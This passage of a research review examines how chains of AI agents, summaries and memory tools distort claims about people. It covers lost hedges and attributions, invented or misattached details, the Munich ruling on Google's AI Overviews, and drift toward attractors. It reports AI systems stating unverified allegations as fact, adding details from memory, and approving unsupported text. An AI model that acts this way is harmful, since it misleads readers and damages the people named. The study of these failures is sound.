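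The most convincing explanation is that a chain can keep negative facts while losing negative tone. Suppose a resident writes, "It makes me sick that deputy treasurer Mira Tolvane signed away 40,000 euros of our money without a second signature." A summary might read, "Tolvane approved a 40,000-euro payment without a second signature." Acerbi and Stubbersfield's method would correctly count this as keeping a negative detail, and Ghafouri and Ferrara's would correctly count it as losing disgust.

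This also explains why emotion held steady in the 116 stories and faded in the posts. The stories conveyed emotion through events, such as illness or loneliness, which a summary has to include to make sense. The posts about the new job all described nearly the same events and differed mainly in wording, which a summary can replace. Anger may have outlasted disgust because the angry post included an event, the forced departure, while the disgusted one relied on condemnation and words of revulsion, but this is a guess from two posts. Ghafouri and Ferrara think instead that simple emotions survive better than complex ones. Perez and colleagues mention earlier work by Chuang and colleagues in which models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information, which would also favour events over feelings.

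This is unfavourable to people accused of wrongdoing, because an accusation is the kind of detail that tends to survive, while the accuser's anger, which might have warned readers about their state of mind, is more easily lost. No experiment has followed both the accusation and the anger through the same chain.

The table compares people, ChatGPT-3 and newer models on each bias. "Untested" means none of the chain experiments described here made the comparison. The results for newer models all come from Gemini 3.0 Flash. The human result for disgust comes from an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues that Breithaupt and colleagues cite.

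| Bias | Humans | ChatGPT-3 (2023) | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | favoured overall, but not in early retellings | favoured from the first hop (β = 0.058) | untested |
| Negative over positive events | favoured | favoured (β = 0.117) | untested |
| Ambiguous events resolved negatively | yes | yes (β = 0.183) | untested |
| Social over non-social information | favoured, but not clearly in a partial replication | favoured (β = 0.321) | untested |
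| Gossip over everyday social information | about equal, but favoured in a partial replication | favoured | untested |
| Threats | favoured | favoured (β = 0.523) | untested |
| Biologically impossible events | favoured | favoured, in a combined result (β = 0.076) | untested |
| Happy or sad tone of a story | stable over three retellings | stable over three retellings | joy mostly kept in posts; sadness untested |
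| Anger and anxiety | untested | untested | mostly kept between agents, often lost in text for people |
| Disgust | stable among Americans | untested | almost entirely lost |
| Intense emotional wording | untested | untested | muted |

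## How does an allegation turn into a statement of fact?

An allegation can lose its uncertainty in three ways, and each can happen without the others. The example here is a shortened version of the sentence about Mira Tolvane, the invented deputy treasurer: "Two former colleagues allege that Tolvane approved a payment without a second signature."

- The hedge disappears: "Two former colleagues revealed that Tolvane approved a payment without a second signature." Readers still know who is speaking, but "revealed" implies that the colleagues are right.
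- The attribution disappears: "Tolvane allegedly approved a payment without a second signature." The doubt is still there, but readers can't ask whether the accusers have a grudge.
- A later agent treats the claim as checked. For example, an agent screening candidates for a charity's board reads the allegation and writes "Financial misconduct: yes" on a form. Nobody investigated anything in between.

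The last change can happen even if the source is preserved word for word, because it depends on how an agent uses the text. Researchers have studied all three changes, but with texts about sweeteners, office permissions and fictional colleagues, not accusations against real people.

### Cautious claims get firmer and extreme ones softer

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. In the most cautious version, the connection is "speculative", and in the most extreme, weight loss is a "biological certainty". They sent each version through the same kind of chains as the library article, then scored how assertive the texts were on a scale from 0 (heavily hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain).

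The ten versions started with averages between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended near 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60. The averages of the four most cautious versions rose by between 0.51 and 1.78 points, and those of the five most assertive fell by between 1.29 and 2.60.

The most assertive versions moved further than the most cautious ones, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude from this that the model penalises overconfidence more than excessive caution. But the assertive versions also started further from the common end point, with the most extreme one 2.8 points above it and the most cautious one 2.0 below.

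A text that scores 4.4 is still somewhat tentative and probably resembles the fourth version of the sweetener text, which uses words such as "typically" and "often". Those words suit a general claim about sweeteners but not a single event. Tolvane either had a second signature or she didn't, and "Tolvane typically approved the payment" makes no sense. A model writing with moderate confidence would have to keep a word like "allegedly" or state the act as fact, and the sweetener texts can't show which it would do.

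The choice of topic may also have affected the result. Gemini's training data presumably included a great deal about sweeteners, so the model may have moved every version towards what it had learned. In that case, 4.4 reflects what Gemini learned about the evidence on sweeteners, not a general tendency towards moderate confidence. Gemini has no such knowledge of an obscure deputy treasurer, so it couldn't correct an exaggerated accusation in the same way. Repeating the study with other topics, including invented people, would distinguish between the two explanations.

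These results seem to conflict with those for the library article, where half of the hedges were gone after one hop. This is partly because the two were measured differently. Ghafouri and Ferrara looked for two particular hedges in the library texts, but rated the overall tone of the sweetener texts. A text can lose a particular hedge and still be tentative. For example, one of the final library texts no longer included "likely to increase" but warned of "potential" overruns.

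The cautious sweetener texts also had redundant hedges. One calls a view "perhaps theoretically possible", which would still be uncertain if an agent deleted "perhaps". A news story often has only one "allegedly" for each accusation, and deleting it turns the accusation into a statement of fact. The library article is therefore probably the better guide to what happens to an allegation.

Firmer wording may also help a claim spread. In the reader experiment, people's willingness to share the hedged sweetener text rose from 3.19 to 4.20 out of 7 after the chain rewrote it. Readers also found its level of confidence more appropriate (4.74, up from 3.72). As with the credibility ratings, the awkward wording of the original may explain much of both increases.

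### How a casual remark becomes a record

Some assistants use memory products, which pick out facts from conversations and store them. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two of them, mem0 and LangMem, with remarks about an invented employee called Alice. One was an aside that "Alice made admin last Friday", meaning she now had wide access to the company's systems. mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

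Both products rewrote 100% of the remarks as flat statements of fact. A comparison system that saved every message word for word rewrote none.

The test clearly shows that the two products removed the attribution, but its figures are weaker evidence about hedges than they seem. Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but the published ones are only casual, and none contains a word such as "probably". The scoring counted a remark as rewritten if the stored version gave Alice's role without a word such as "said" or "noted". The comparison system could hardly fail, because it put the speaker's label in front of every message.

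Kwon tried real hedges in a smaller test of another product, Zep, which stores facts as links between people and things. For 12 invented people, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a statement of fact. But it turned "rumor has it" claims into statements of fact in 11 of 12 cases, and it dropped the attribution from all 12 attributed claims. Zep kept the original messages, so an agent that checked them could still find the hedge.

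A remark can also be true when someone makes it and false by the time an agent uses it. In another test, Alice had been an admin but had since lost that role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their records, and the agent wrongly approved none of the 16 access requests. When the change came up in a conversation the products never received, they still recorded her as an admin in every session, and the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

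The same thing could happen to Tolvane if an assistant stored "Tolvane is under audit" in March and never received the report that cleared her in June. Adding a date wouldn't necessarily help. In one example, mem0 dated Alice's promotion, but the date doesn't show whether she still has the job. LangMem recorded that she was promoted "last week", which stops being true after a week even if she keeps the job.

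### Why "reportedly" gives little protection

Kwon tested which wording agents respond to by giving five models the false claim that Alice was an admin and asking them to decide on access requests. When the claim was a plain assertion, all five wrongly approved 81% of the requests. Adding "a user states" barely changed the rate for four models but lowered it to 47% for the fifth. The hedge "probably" lowered the rate more than this attribution did, to between 0% and 40%.

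The models also acted on claims that put Alice at a disadvantage, which is closer to the position of someone facing an accusation. When she was an admin but the memory described her as a viewer, all three models in this test refused every legitimate request. When the memory instead described her as "probably" a viewer, two of the three no longer refused.

A further test compared more kinds of wording. The table shows how often each model wrongly gave Alice access, with 20 decisions per figure.

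| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| "Sources say" | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| "Reportedly" | 85% | 85% | 60% |
| "Allegedly" | 35% | 35% | 75% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| "Unverified" | 0% | 0% | 15% |

"Reportedly" and "sources say" had almost no effect, which is a problem for people in news stories because journalists often use both. "Allegedly" worked better, but Llama still acted on claims containing it three quarters of the time.

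Kwon read the reasons that the models gave for approving requests when Alice was "reportedly" an admin. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never treated the word as a warning and reasoned as if she were an admin. Sonnet pointed out the weak evidence in 18 of 19 approvals. So some models seem to overlook the hedge, while others point it out but don't treat it as enough reason to refuse.

Kwon leaves open why "reportedly" in particular has so little effect. One possible explanation is that news writers often use it for claims that another outlet has already published, so models may have learned to associate it with having a source rather than with doubt. Stronger models may handle such wording better. GPT-5.4 wrongly approved only 5% of requests across three kinds of hearsay, including "reportedly", compared with 27% to 54% for the original five models.

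### Why a second source helped more than a label

A developer might try to solve this by attaching a warning to every stored claim. When Kwon labelled mem0's confident records "unverified", wrong approvals fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. But with the label, even when the record was correct, one model passed on 74% of requests for review instead of deciding them.

A stronger warning, which told agents not to trust the record, stopped all the wrong approvals. But the agents no longer approved any requests, including those they should have approved, and were no better at telling true records from false ones.

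Giving agents a staff directory to check worked much better. Three models handled all the requests correctly and passed none on. The directory helped because it contained Alice's actual role, while a label was only a warning to be careful. However, Kwon made sure the directory was always right, whereas a second news article about Tolvane might repeat the first one's mistake.

### Unchecked claims that pass as checked

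Sometimes a text states that nobody has checked a claim, and a later agent removes that statement. Hu (2026) measured this in *Silence Is Endorsement*, using claims that someone had authorised an office action, such as resetting a password. Each claim included the word "unverified". Five small open models summarised some of the claims, and five compressed others into notes for an agent's memory. Two stronger models then judged whether each result still made clear that the claim was unverified.

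The summaries lost this information in 10% to 13% of cases, and the memory notes in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. Most of the losses in the summaries came from the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B lost the information in none of its 12 summaries but in 90% of its 50 memory notes. The task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model, and memory notes are riskier than ordinary summaries.

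A summary could keep the warning but still separate it from the claim. One summary stated that an action "is authorized and within policy" and then added, "Verification not available." A similar text about Tolvane might read, "Tolvane approved the payment without a second signature. Some details await confirmation." Readers would probably assume that the uncertain details were minor.

Models deciding whether to approve actions approved risky ones far more often when claims were no longer marked as unverified. Naming the requester was less effective at preventing these approvals than including the word "unverified".

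An agent's own uncertainty can also disappear, even if the source contained no hedge. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, a position paper that is mainly conceptual. Suppose an agent has to work out which of three people an old document means by "the treasurer". It might give Tolvane a probability of 95% and the others 3% and 2%, or it might be almost undecided, at 36%, 34% and 30%. If it picks the most likely person, it writes "Tolvane" in both cases.

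Shi and colleagues measure the lost uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each option, and an entropy of 0 means complete certainty. The confident agent's entropy is 0.33 bits and the undecided agent's is 1.58, almost the maximum for three options. Once either agent writes down a single name, the entropy of what it passes on is 0, so the next agent can't tell a firm identification from a near guess.

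One proposal is to pass on a signal from the model's internal state along with its text. In a test with trivia questions and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, such signals showed the model's uncertainty better than its answers, numerical scores or written explanations did. But developers often lack access to a model's internal state, and people can't read these signals, so the signals would do little to help a person find out why a text names her.

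### Storing the original wording, source and date

The obvious remedy is to keep the information that agents tend to remove. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends storing every memory with its source, time, level of confidence and history of changes. Without these details, a later check can examine only the wording of the text.

In the simplest fix, Kwon told the model that wrote the memories to keep hedges and attributions and never turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. Wrong approvals based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The instruction didn't stop agents from acting on statements that had been confident and correct from the start.

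Labelled fields can help a hedge survive further compression. In a later study, *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), Kwon tested them with 60 claims about fictional colleagues. A record of the allegation against Tolvane would look like this:

- Claim: Tolvane approved a 40,000-euro payment without a second signature
- Source: two former colleagues
- Certainty: unverified
- As of: the date of the article

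Other versions put the same information in brackets after the claim instead of in fields. A model then had to condense eight notes into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 30.3% of the records with fields and 14.4% of those with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%, respectively. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help.

Even with fields, a lot was lost. Under the 25-word limit, though, Haiku stored 11% of the claims with fields as plain facts, compared with 28% of the bracketed claims. It dropped most of the other lost claims entirely, which is better for an accused person than an unqualified accusation.

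The fields helped least when sources disagreed about a claim. On the seven such claims, they improved Haiku's results by about 12 percentage points and Sonnet's by almost nothing. An accusation that someone denies is a claim of this kind, and the record above has no field for Tolvane's denial. Adding one seems sensible, but Kwon didn't test that.

Restoring a hedge after an agent has dropped it is less promising. In a small pilot, Kwon had a model repair eight of ten notes, which lengthened the input text by 23%. None of the final results changed, because the model usually restored the hedge in brackets and the next compression removed it.

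Keeping the complete original avoids these losses, but using it takes more time and more input tokens. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of answering questions about long conversations. Answers based only on summaries were correct 75.5% of the time. Reading the original messages raised this to 87.3%, but took 17.18 seconds and 7,398 input tokens per question.

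Their compromise links each summary to the original messages, and a small model decides when to open the originals. This method got 85.1% of answers right in 6.76 seconds. It used 3,396 input tokens, or about 3,980 including what the small model read, so it cut input by closer to 46% than the 54% they report.

The small model recognised only 72% of the questions for which the summary was inadequate and the original would have helped. Such inadequacy might be especially easy to miss when the summary states an allegation as fact, because a sentence like "Tolvane approved the payment without a second signature" looks like a complete answer and gives an agent no reason to open the original.

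The sources an agent cites for a memory may also cover only some of the conversation that supports it, as *Memory Is a Derivation* points out. In Tolvane's case, a link to the accusation might leave out a later message with her denial or the audit result. Storing the original also preserves the accusation after auditors clear her, so the system has to link their finding to the accusation.

None of this helps if the original claim was confident and false. Suppose a former colleague falsely wrote, "I watched Tolvane approve the payment alone." A perfect memory would keep the lie word for word, with the right name and date. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system that links every fact to its source, acknowledges that such links establish "source support, not external truth". To expose the lie, an agent would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as the payment file with both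 signatures on it.

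## Where do added and misattached details come from?

A lying source can put a false claim about someone into a chain, but an agent can also add one that no source ever made. Suppose an agent receives the sentence, "Mira Tolvane worked with Piet Marran, who resigned in 2019 over an unpaid tax bill." Marran is as fictional as Tolvane. The agent could go wrong in three ways:

- It adds a new detail: "Tolvane, a former banker, worked with Piet Marran."
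- It changes a relation: "Tolvane supervised Piet Marran."
- It attaches a true detail to the wrong person: "Tolvane, who worked with Piet Marran, resigned in 2019 over an unpaid tax bill."

Anyone who compares the versions can spot "former banker", because nothing in the source matches it. The misplaced resignation is harder to catch, since the source mentions a resignation, a year and a tax bill. A web search would also find a real resignation, so a quick fact-check might seem to confirm the claim. "Supervised" is easy to overlook because both names are right, but it makes Tolvane responsible for Marran's work.

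In *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) sorted errors about real people in a similar way. They took sentences from Wikipedia biographies, had GPT-4 plant an error in each, and asked native speakers to label the results. An entity error gives the wrong name or thing, such as calling the founder of an Indonesian party the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan. A relation error uses the wrong verb or preposition, such as saying that someone's parents "got together" when they had separated. In a sentence-level error, a large part of the statement contradicts the evidence.

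These labels describe which words are wrong but not where they came from. Somebody did found the Democratic Party of Japan, so a model that made this error by itself might have invented the claim or taken it from another politician's life. The planted errors also don't show how often models make mistakes. Some are less plausible than anything a model would normally add, such as the claim that a man who lived in the time of the prophet Muhammad won the Nobel Prize for Physics.

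### How often models are wrong about people

FActScore is the best-known test of what models know about people. A model writes a biography, and a checker splits it into single claims and looks for support for each one. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), the original study found support for only 58% of ChatGPT's claims, or 66% when the model could retrieve documents. OpenAI later ran the test on seven of its models, including GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family, and found error rates from about 4% to 38% without web browsing. The five models it also tested with browsing had error rates from 1% to 6%.

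Models rarely decline to answer when they lack the information. When *FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o with single questions, the model got 31.7% of facts about relations between people or organisations wrong and declined to answer only 2.5% of the time.

An average rate is a poor guide to the risk for a particular person, because models have far more information about some people than others. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested whether models could name who wrote academic papers, and found that they made more errors about papers with few citations, across models and disciplines. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models questions with two scientists as the possible answers. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) had models write long texts about rivers, disasters and cars rather than people, but it includes figures for GPT-5. In the table, a "well-known" pair of scientists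 includes at least one in the top 1% by fame.

| Task | Model | Errors, well-known | Errors, less known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two scientists | GPT, high setting | 5% | 11% |
| Choosing between two scientists | DeepSeek, low setting | 28% | 38% |
| Writing about rivers, disasters and cars | GPT-5 | 12% to 26% | 37% to 50% |
| Writing about rivers, disasters and cars | Llama | 28% to 47% | 57% to 75% |

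GPT-5's successors may do better, but the gap between famous and obscure subjects appears in every row, including those for the stronger models.

Models erred less often on the scientist questions when the wrong answer was the more famous scientist. This doesn't support the idea that models give obscure people's achievements to famous ones. The wrong answer was the more famous scientist in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those that the models got wrong. The GPT model erred 8% of the time when the wrong answer was the more famous scientist and 14% of the time when it wasn't. Perhaps famous scientists are easier to rule out because a model has more information about them. If so, models are more likely to confuse an obscure person with somebody equally obscure.

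### When the text leaves a gap

These tests make a model answer from memory. An agent in a chain has a text to work from, so its errors also depend on whether it uses its memory. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with the names of 995 public figures whose Wikipedia pages had the most views.

They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave these people the famous names. Some texts contradicted the celebrity's real life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others described the person only as having "recently joined a community choir", with no mention of their work, age or country. Three models had to label each person's occupation, age group, country and gender from the text alone, and to answer "cannot determine" if the information wasn't there. For comparison, the models also labeled the same texts with made-up names.

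The three models recognised 93% to 99% of the celebrities, but they followed the text every time it contradicted a celebrity's real details. When the text left out a detail, GPT-5.6 Luna often added it. With the celebrity's name in the text rather than a made-up one, it gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often, their age group 14.9 points more often and their country 6.8 points more often. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not add missing details like this.

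The clearest experimental case of true details attached to the wrong person involves text about a choir singer with the same name as a celebrity. Of the labels that Luna added from memory, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so a fact-checker would approve nearly all of them.

Luna filled more gaps when the prompt said inaccurate annotators would be removed (up 8.7 points) or offered a bonus for every specific answer (up 12.4 points). Many office forms create similar pressure by requiring an entry in every field. Adding one sentence warning that the person might share a name with a celebrity stopped the gap-filling, as did replacing the name with a placeholder, though both had some drawbacks when the models labelled gender. In a chain, a placeholder would help only if something put the right name back at the end.

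A famous name can also affect a judgement without adding any fact. Wang and Song had the models rate job applicants whose profiles listed only hobbies. A famous name raised an applicant's leadership rating by 0.28 points out of ten with Gemini and 0.22 with Luna.

Whether a text contradicts a false detail or just omits the subject could matter a great deal in a chain. A source that gives a councillor's occupation helps prevent agents from confusing her with an actor of the same name. If an early summary cuts her occupation, a later agent has nothing to contradict the mistake and may say she is an actor. Losing true details would then make it easier for agents to add false ones. This is a prediction about chains, because Wang and Song tested only single steps and category labels.

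### The Munich ruling

A German court case documents a mix-up in Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that millions of people see above their search results. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ordered Google on 28 May to stop making false claims in these summaries about the two plaintiffs, a publishing house with twelve imprints and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

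In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the publishing house's online shop. The search produced an overview that began with "yes" and described subscription traps, bills for services after phone calls that never took place, and frequent changes of name. The publishers argued that these details came from information about other companies, with which they had no connection.

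The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies or said that they often changed names. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about another business and didn't mention the publishers. So the overview had invented a connection between the companies, and accusations against one could then be attached to another.

Some of the other claims may have had a basis. Google pointed to customer reviews and forum posts complaining about the publishers' unfulfilled subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders. The court barred eight of the ten claims the publishing house had challenged and rejected the rest of its request. The ruling was a temporary injunction, so the publishers had to make a plausible case but did not have to prove it in a full trial. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google plans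 to appeal. Google also said that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate.

Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that the overview was a complete statement and gave readers no reason to check. Google itself could have caught the invented connection by comparing the overview with the linked pages, without contacting anyone. By the time of the judgment, the same search terms produced an overview that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

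The case involved companies, so the European data protection law that covers individuals did not apply, and the court relied on German law instead. The mechanism could easily affect a person, since many people share a name with someone else. Unlike Google's users, an agent that received only the overview would have no links to check.

### A score that mixes omission with invention

The overview combined many sources in a single step. Additions in long chains are harder to measure, partly because some scores don't distinguish them from omissions. For example, Maurya and colleagues had GPT-4o agents with 21 personas rewrite ten news articles. Their misinformation score counts every answer that the auditing model can't recover, whether the text omits the fact or gets it wrong.

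In the main experiment, the same persona made all 30 rewrites in a chain. Maurya and colleagues classified the 210 pairs of persona and article by average score. They labelled 47 "factual error" (a score of up to 1), 97 "lie" (above 1 and up to 3) and 66 "propaganda" (above 3).

The differences between personas make more sense if the score mainly measures missing facts. The young parent had the worst average, 5.48. This persona was instructed to remove or play down anything unsuitable for children, and the article with the highest scores was about murder, rape and robbery statistics, so an agent that followed the prompt would have cut most of the answers. The sensationalist news agency, instructed to "exaggerate the stakes of the situation", averaged between 2 and 3. A persona instructed to replace difficult terms with its own interpretation, "even if your interpretation might be incorrect",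 was among the most accurate, with an average below 2.

When a second experiment assigned the personas at random within each chain, the share of chains in the "propaganda" range rose from 31% to 85%. Maurya and colleagues see this as a sign that mixed audiences quickly turn small distortions into serious ones. Omission explains the rise at least as well. A fact reaches the end of a mixed chain only if the parent, the lifestyle influencer, the religious leader and the startup founder all keep it, and each has instructions to emphasise something different.

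Several of the articles named real people, including Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and the tennis player Jack Draper. The article with the lowest scores was about 12-year-old robotics enthusiast Maya Kamat and her teacher. With a single persona, 20 of the 21 chains for this article stayed in the lowest range. But Maurya and colleagues didn't score the claims about people separately. A version that left out Maya's robot would lose the same point as one that credited the robot to her teacher.

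The three grades in Liu's puzzle experiment would have distinguished the two. When agents lengthen messages, as some did in the rumour and relay experiments, they also have more room to add details that questions about the source would not reveal.

### Why rewriting favours the expected

A model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on the text in front of it and what it learned in training. When the text contains an unusual detail, the model usually copies it but occasionally writes a more common one instead. The reverse change is rarer, because once the text contains the common detail, both the text and the training make that detail the likelier choice. At each hop in a chain, a model has another chance to replace an unusual detail with a common one.

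The psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out a mathematical version of this process in 2007, under the name of iterated learning. Each learner in their model sees data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced the data, and then produces new data for the next learner. For example, the hypothesis might be a grammatical rule and the data a few sentences that follow it. Before seeing any data, the learner considers some hypotheses more probable than others. These starting probabilities are the learner's prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data:

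P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. Griffiths and Kalish showed that if each learner picks a hypothesis at random with these probabilities, the chain eventually produces each hypothesis with its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The data it produces then have the overall probabilities P(d). The next learner picks hypothesis h with probability

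Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. So the prior reproduces itself at every step. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't settle into a regular cycle, it also moves towards the prior from every other starting point. Giving each learner more data slows this down but doesn't change where the chain ends up.

The result depends on strong assumptions. All the learners must share the same prior and the same way of producing data, and each must see only the previous learner's data. They must also choose hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability. Learners who instead always choose the most probable hypothesis can end up favouring it more strongly than the prior does.

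A chain of agents meets some of these conditions if every agent is the same model and sees only the previous version. But an agent can often copy a sentence without forming a hypothesis about what it is based on. Perez and colleagues also prefer not to assume that language models have priors the way people do. The theory is therefore better at explaining the direction of drift than at predicting its speed or end point.

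### A worked example with two job titles

A simplified chain shows how small errors build up. Suppose Tolvane's town calls her its "deputy chamberlain", an accurate but unusual title. At each hop, an agent changes "deputy chamberlain" to the more common "deputy treasurer" with probability 0.04, or changes "deputy treasurer" back with probability 0.01. These numbers are made up for illustration.

If a(n) is the share of chains with the accurate title after n hops, then

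a(n+1) = 0.96 a(n) + 0.01 (1 − a(n)) = 0.95 a(n) + 0.01

Starting from an accurate source, where a(0) = 1, this gives

a(n) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95^n

The accurate share is about 89% after three hops, 68% after ten and 26% after 50. It levels off at 20%, where as many chains correct the title as lose it at each hop. That final level depends on the ratio of the probabilities of losing and correcting the title, and their sum determines how quickly the share approaches it.

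The same 20% would result if the source had the wrong title. After enough hops, the title in the text depends only on the model's tendencies, so a reader can't infer from it what the source called her. Testing a single hop would give little warning of this, because the title would be correct 96% of the time.

The assumption that agents sometimes restore the title is optimistic. An agent that reads "deputy treasurer" has no reason to write "deputy chamberlain" unless other details in the text suggest it or the agent knows something about the town. In the name-swap test, the agents had no information they could use to restore the owner's name. Without any corrections, the accurate share after n hops is 0.96^n, or 66% after ten hops and 13% after 50.

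### How Perez and colleagues estimated attractors

In the example, 20% is an attractor. Perez and colleagues looked for attractors in real chains with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. For each combination of model and task, they plotted a property of the text after 50 hops, such as its positivity, against the same property in the source. They then fitted a straight line:

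final = I + s × initial

The slope s measures how much the final text still depends on the source. If s is 1 and I is 0, the chain preserves the property on average. If s is 0, all chains end at the same average whatever the source. When s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at I / (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call the attractor's position. They define the attractor's strength as 1 − s.

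The two-title example follows the same formula if the property is the share of accurate texts. Over 50 hops, s is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so the attractor has a position of 0.2 and a strength of about 0.92.

All the real combinations had an attractor by this definition, but the definition counts any fitted slope between −1 and 1, however weak the attraction. A straight line can also hide what happens to individual texts. With both Llama models, the positivity scores gathered around two separate values, so a single estimated attractor could fall between them, where few texts ended up. Perez and colleagues checked their method by comparing attractors estimated from the first ten hops with the texts after 50 hops, and judged by eye that the predictions held up.

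The pull was strongest when agents were told to continue the text, weaker when they were told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it without changing the meaning. Perez and colleagues' explanation is that agents rely more on their own tendencies when the task doesn't require them to stay close to the source. They tested this by changing only how much variation the instructions allowed, and more freedom again produced stronger attractors. Making the models' word choices more random strengthened the pull in the rephrasing and inspiration tasks, but not in the continuation task.

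The results of the "continue" task also have a simpler explanation. Each agent writes what comes next instead of retelling what it received, so after 50 continuations the text has moved on to other events and its tone would probably no longer match the source. The comparison between rephrasing and taking inspiration is more relevant to news about people, because it resembles the difference between a careful summary and a loose rewrite.

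Toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, had stronger attractors than the other properties and fell quickly to almost nothing. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral wrote less toxic versions than the small Llama model at the first hop, but by the ninth hop Llama's versions were much less toxic.

None of these properties concerns facts about people. The stereotype bias in ChatGPT's retellings is closer to an attractor that does, but that experiment used only three hops and didn't vary the starting point.

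### Chains that repeat themselves

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tracked whole sentences instead of scores. They took the first sentence of 450 news articles, book summaries and film scripts, and had models rephrase each one 50 times. A process is Markovian if its next state depends only on its present state, which is true of any chain whose agents see only the latest version.

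The outcome depended mainly on how the models selected words. When a model always selected the most probable next word, its chains soon settled on one sentence or cycled through a few. One chain using the model Qwen alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models selected words partly at random, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. Switching between prompts or models added more variety, but some sentences still reappeared.

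A chain that repeats itself can still be inaccurate. Given the same sentence about the prologue, Llama wrote "The story commences with a prologue" and then alternated between that and "The narrative begins with a prologue". The word "we" disappeared at the first hop and never returned. A wrong job title that got into such a cycle would also stay there, with no chance of the 1% correction in the example.

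Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly within 50 hops, but single sentences within them often did. So an article about someone could keep changing while one false sentence in it stayed the same.

Geng and colleagues also state a general limit on what a chain can recover. Let X and Y be two probability distributions over possible sentences, and let P be one hop of rewriting. Then

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

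where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two distributions are. Suppose one chain starts from "Tolvane supervised Marran" and another from "Marran supervised Tolvane". If the agents use the same model and instruction and have no outside information, further rewriting can never make it easier to tell which source a version came from. At best, the chains preserve the difference. Putting a stronger model later in the chain doesn't remove this limit.

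In their analysis, every text drifts to the same expected form only if all starting points lead to one common set of sentences, and nothing guarantees this for a language model. Two biographies might settle into two different cycles, each with its own errors.

None of these experiments on attractors and cycles tested whether facts about named people drift towards a typical career, crime or reputation. Some of the news sentences in Geng and colleagues' study probably named real people, but the reported measures cover variety and overlap in wording. Wang and Song tested what models add to texts with famous names, but only over one step.

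## What changes when agents can read other sources about the person?

In a closed chain, each agent sees only the message from the agent before it. Most of the experiments with retold stories and news articles use this design. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes it as common in working systems too, where a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer take turns. In its example, the reviewer approves a passage about Boeing's costs as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". The reviewer has no source documents, so it can only check whether the text is internally consistent. A text that presents the allegation against Mira Tolvane as fact would pass this check.

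In an open chain, each agent also sees evidence from outside the chain, such as the original article, a public record or another outlet's report. In Yibo Liu's puzzle worlds, when a note in an ordinary chain got a rule wrong, the two strongest models corrected it in the next note only 16% and 20% of the time. Asking the models to revise the inherited note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, helped little, but letting them reread the full record helped far more.

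But other sources about a person can be slanted or repeat the same mistake. Two experiments from October 2026 gave agents such sources.

### Thirty-two officials facing recall

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) reports one of the few chain experiments about real people. In 2025, campaigners in Taiwan tried to remove elected officials before their terms ended. The researchers used 32 of these cases, involving 31 legislators and a mayor. In each case, three agents in turn judged whether voters should remove the official.

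Every agent read background from Wikipedia and posts from the officials' own Facebook pages. It then passed the next agent a verdict on a seven-point scale, a confidence score and a short written reason. The researchers converted the verdicts to a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly for it). They used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in nine arrangements.

In the main condition, the first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, mostly in favour of recall. Another condition used ten comments that were mostly against recall. The table shows how far each set moved the verdicts, compared with matching chains in which no agent saw comments.

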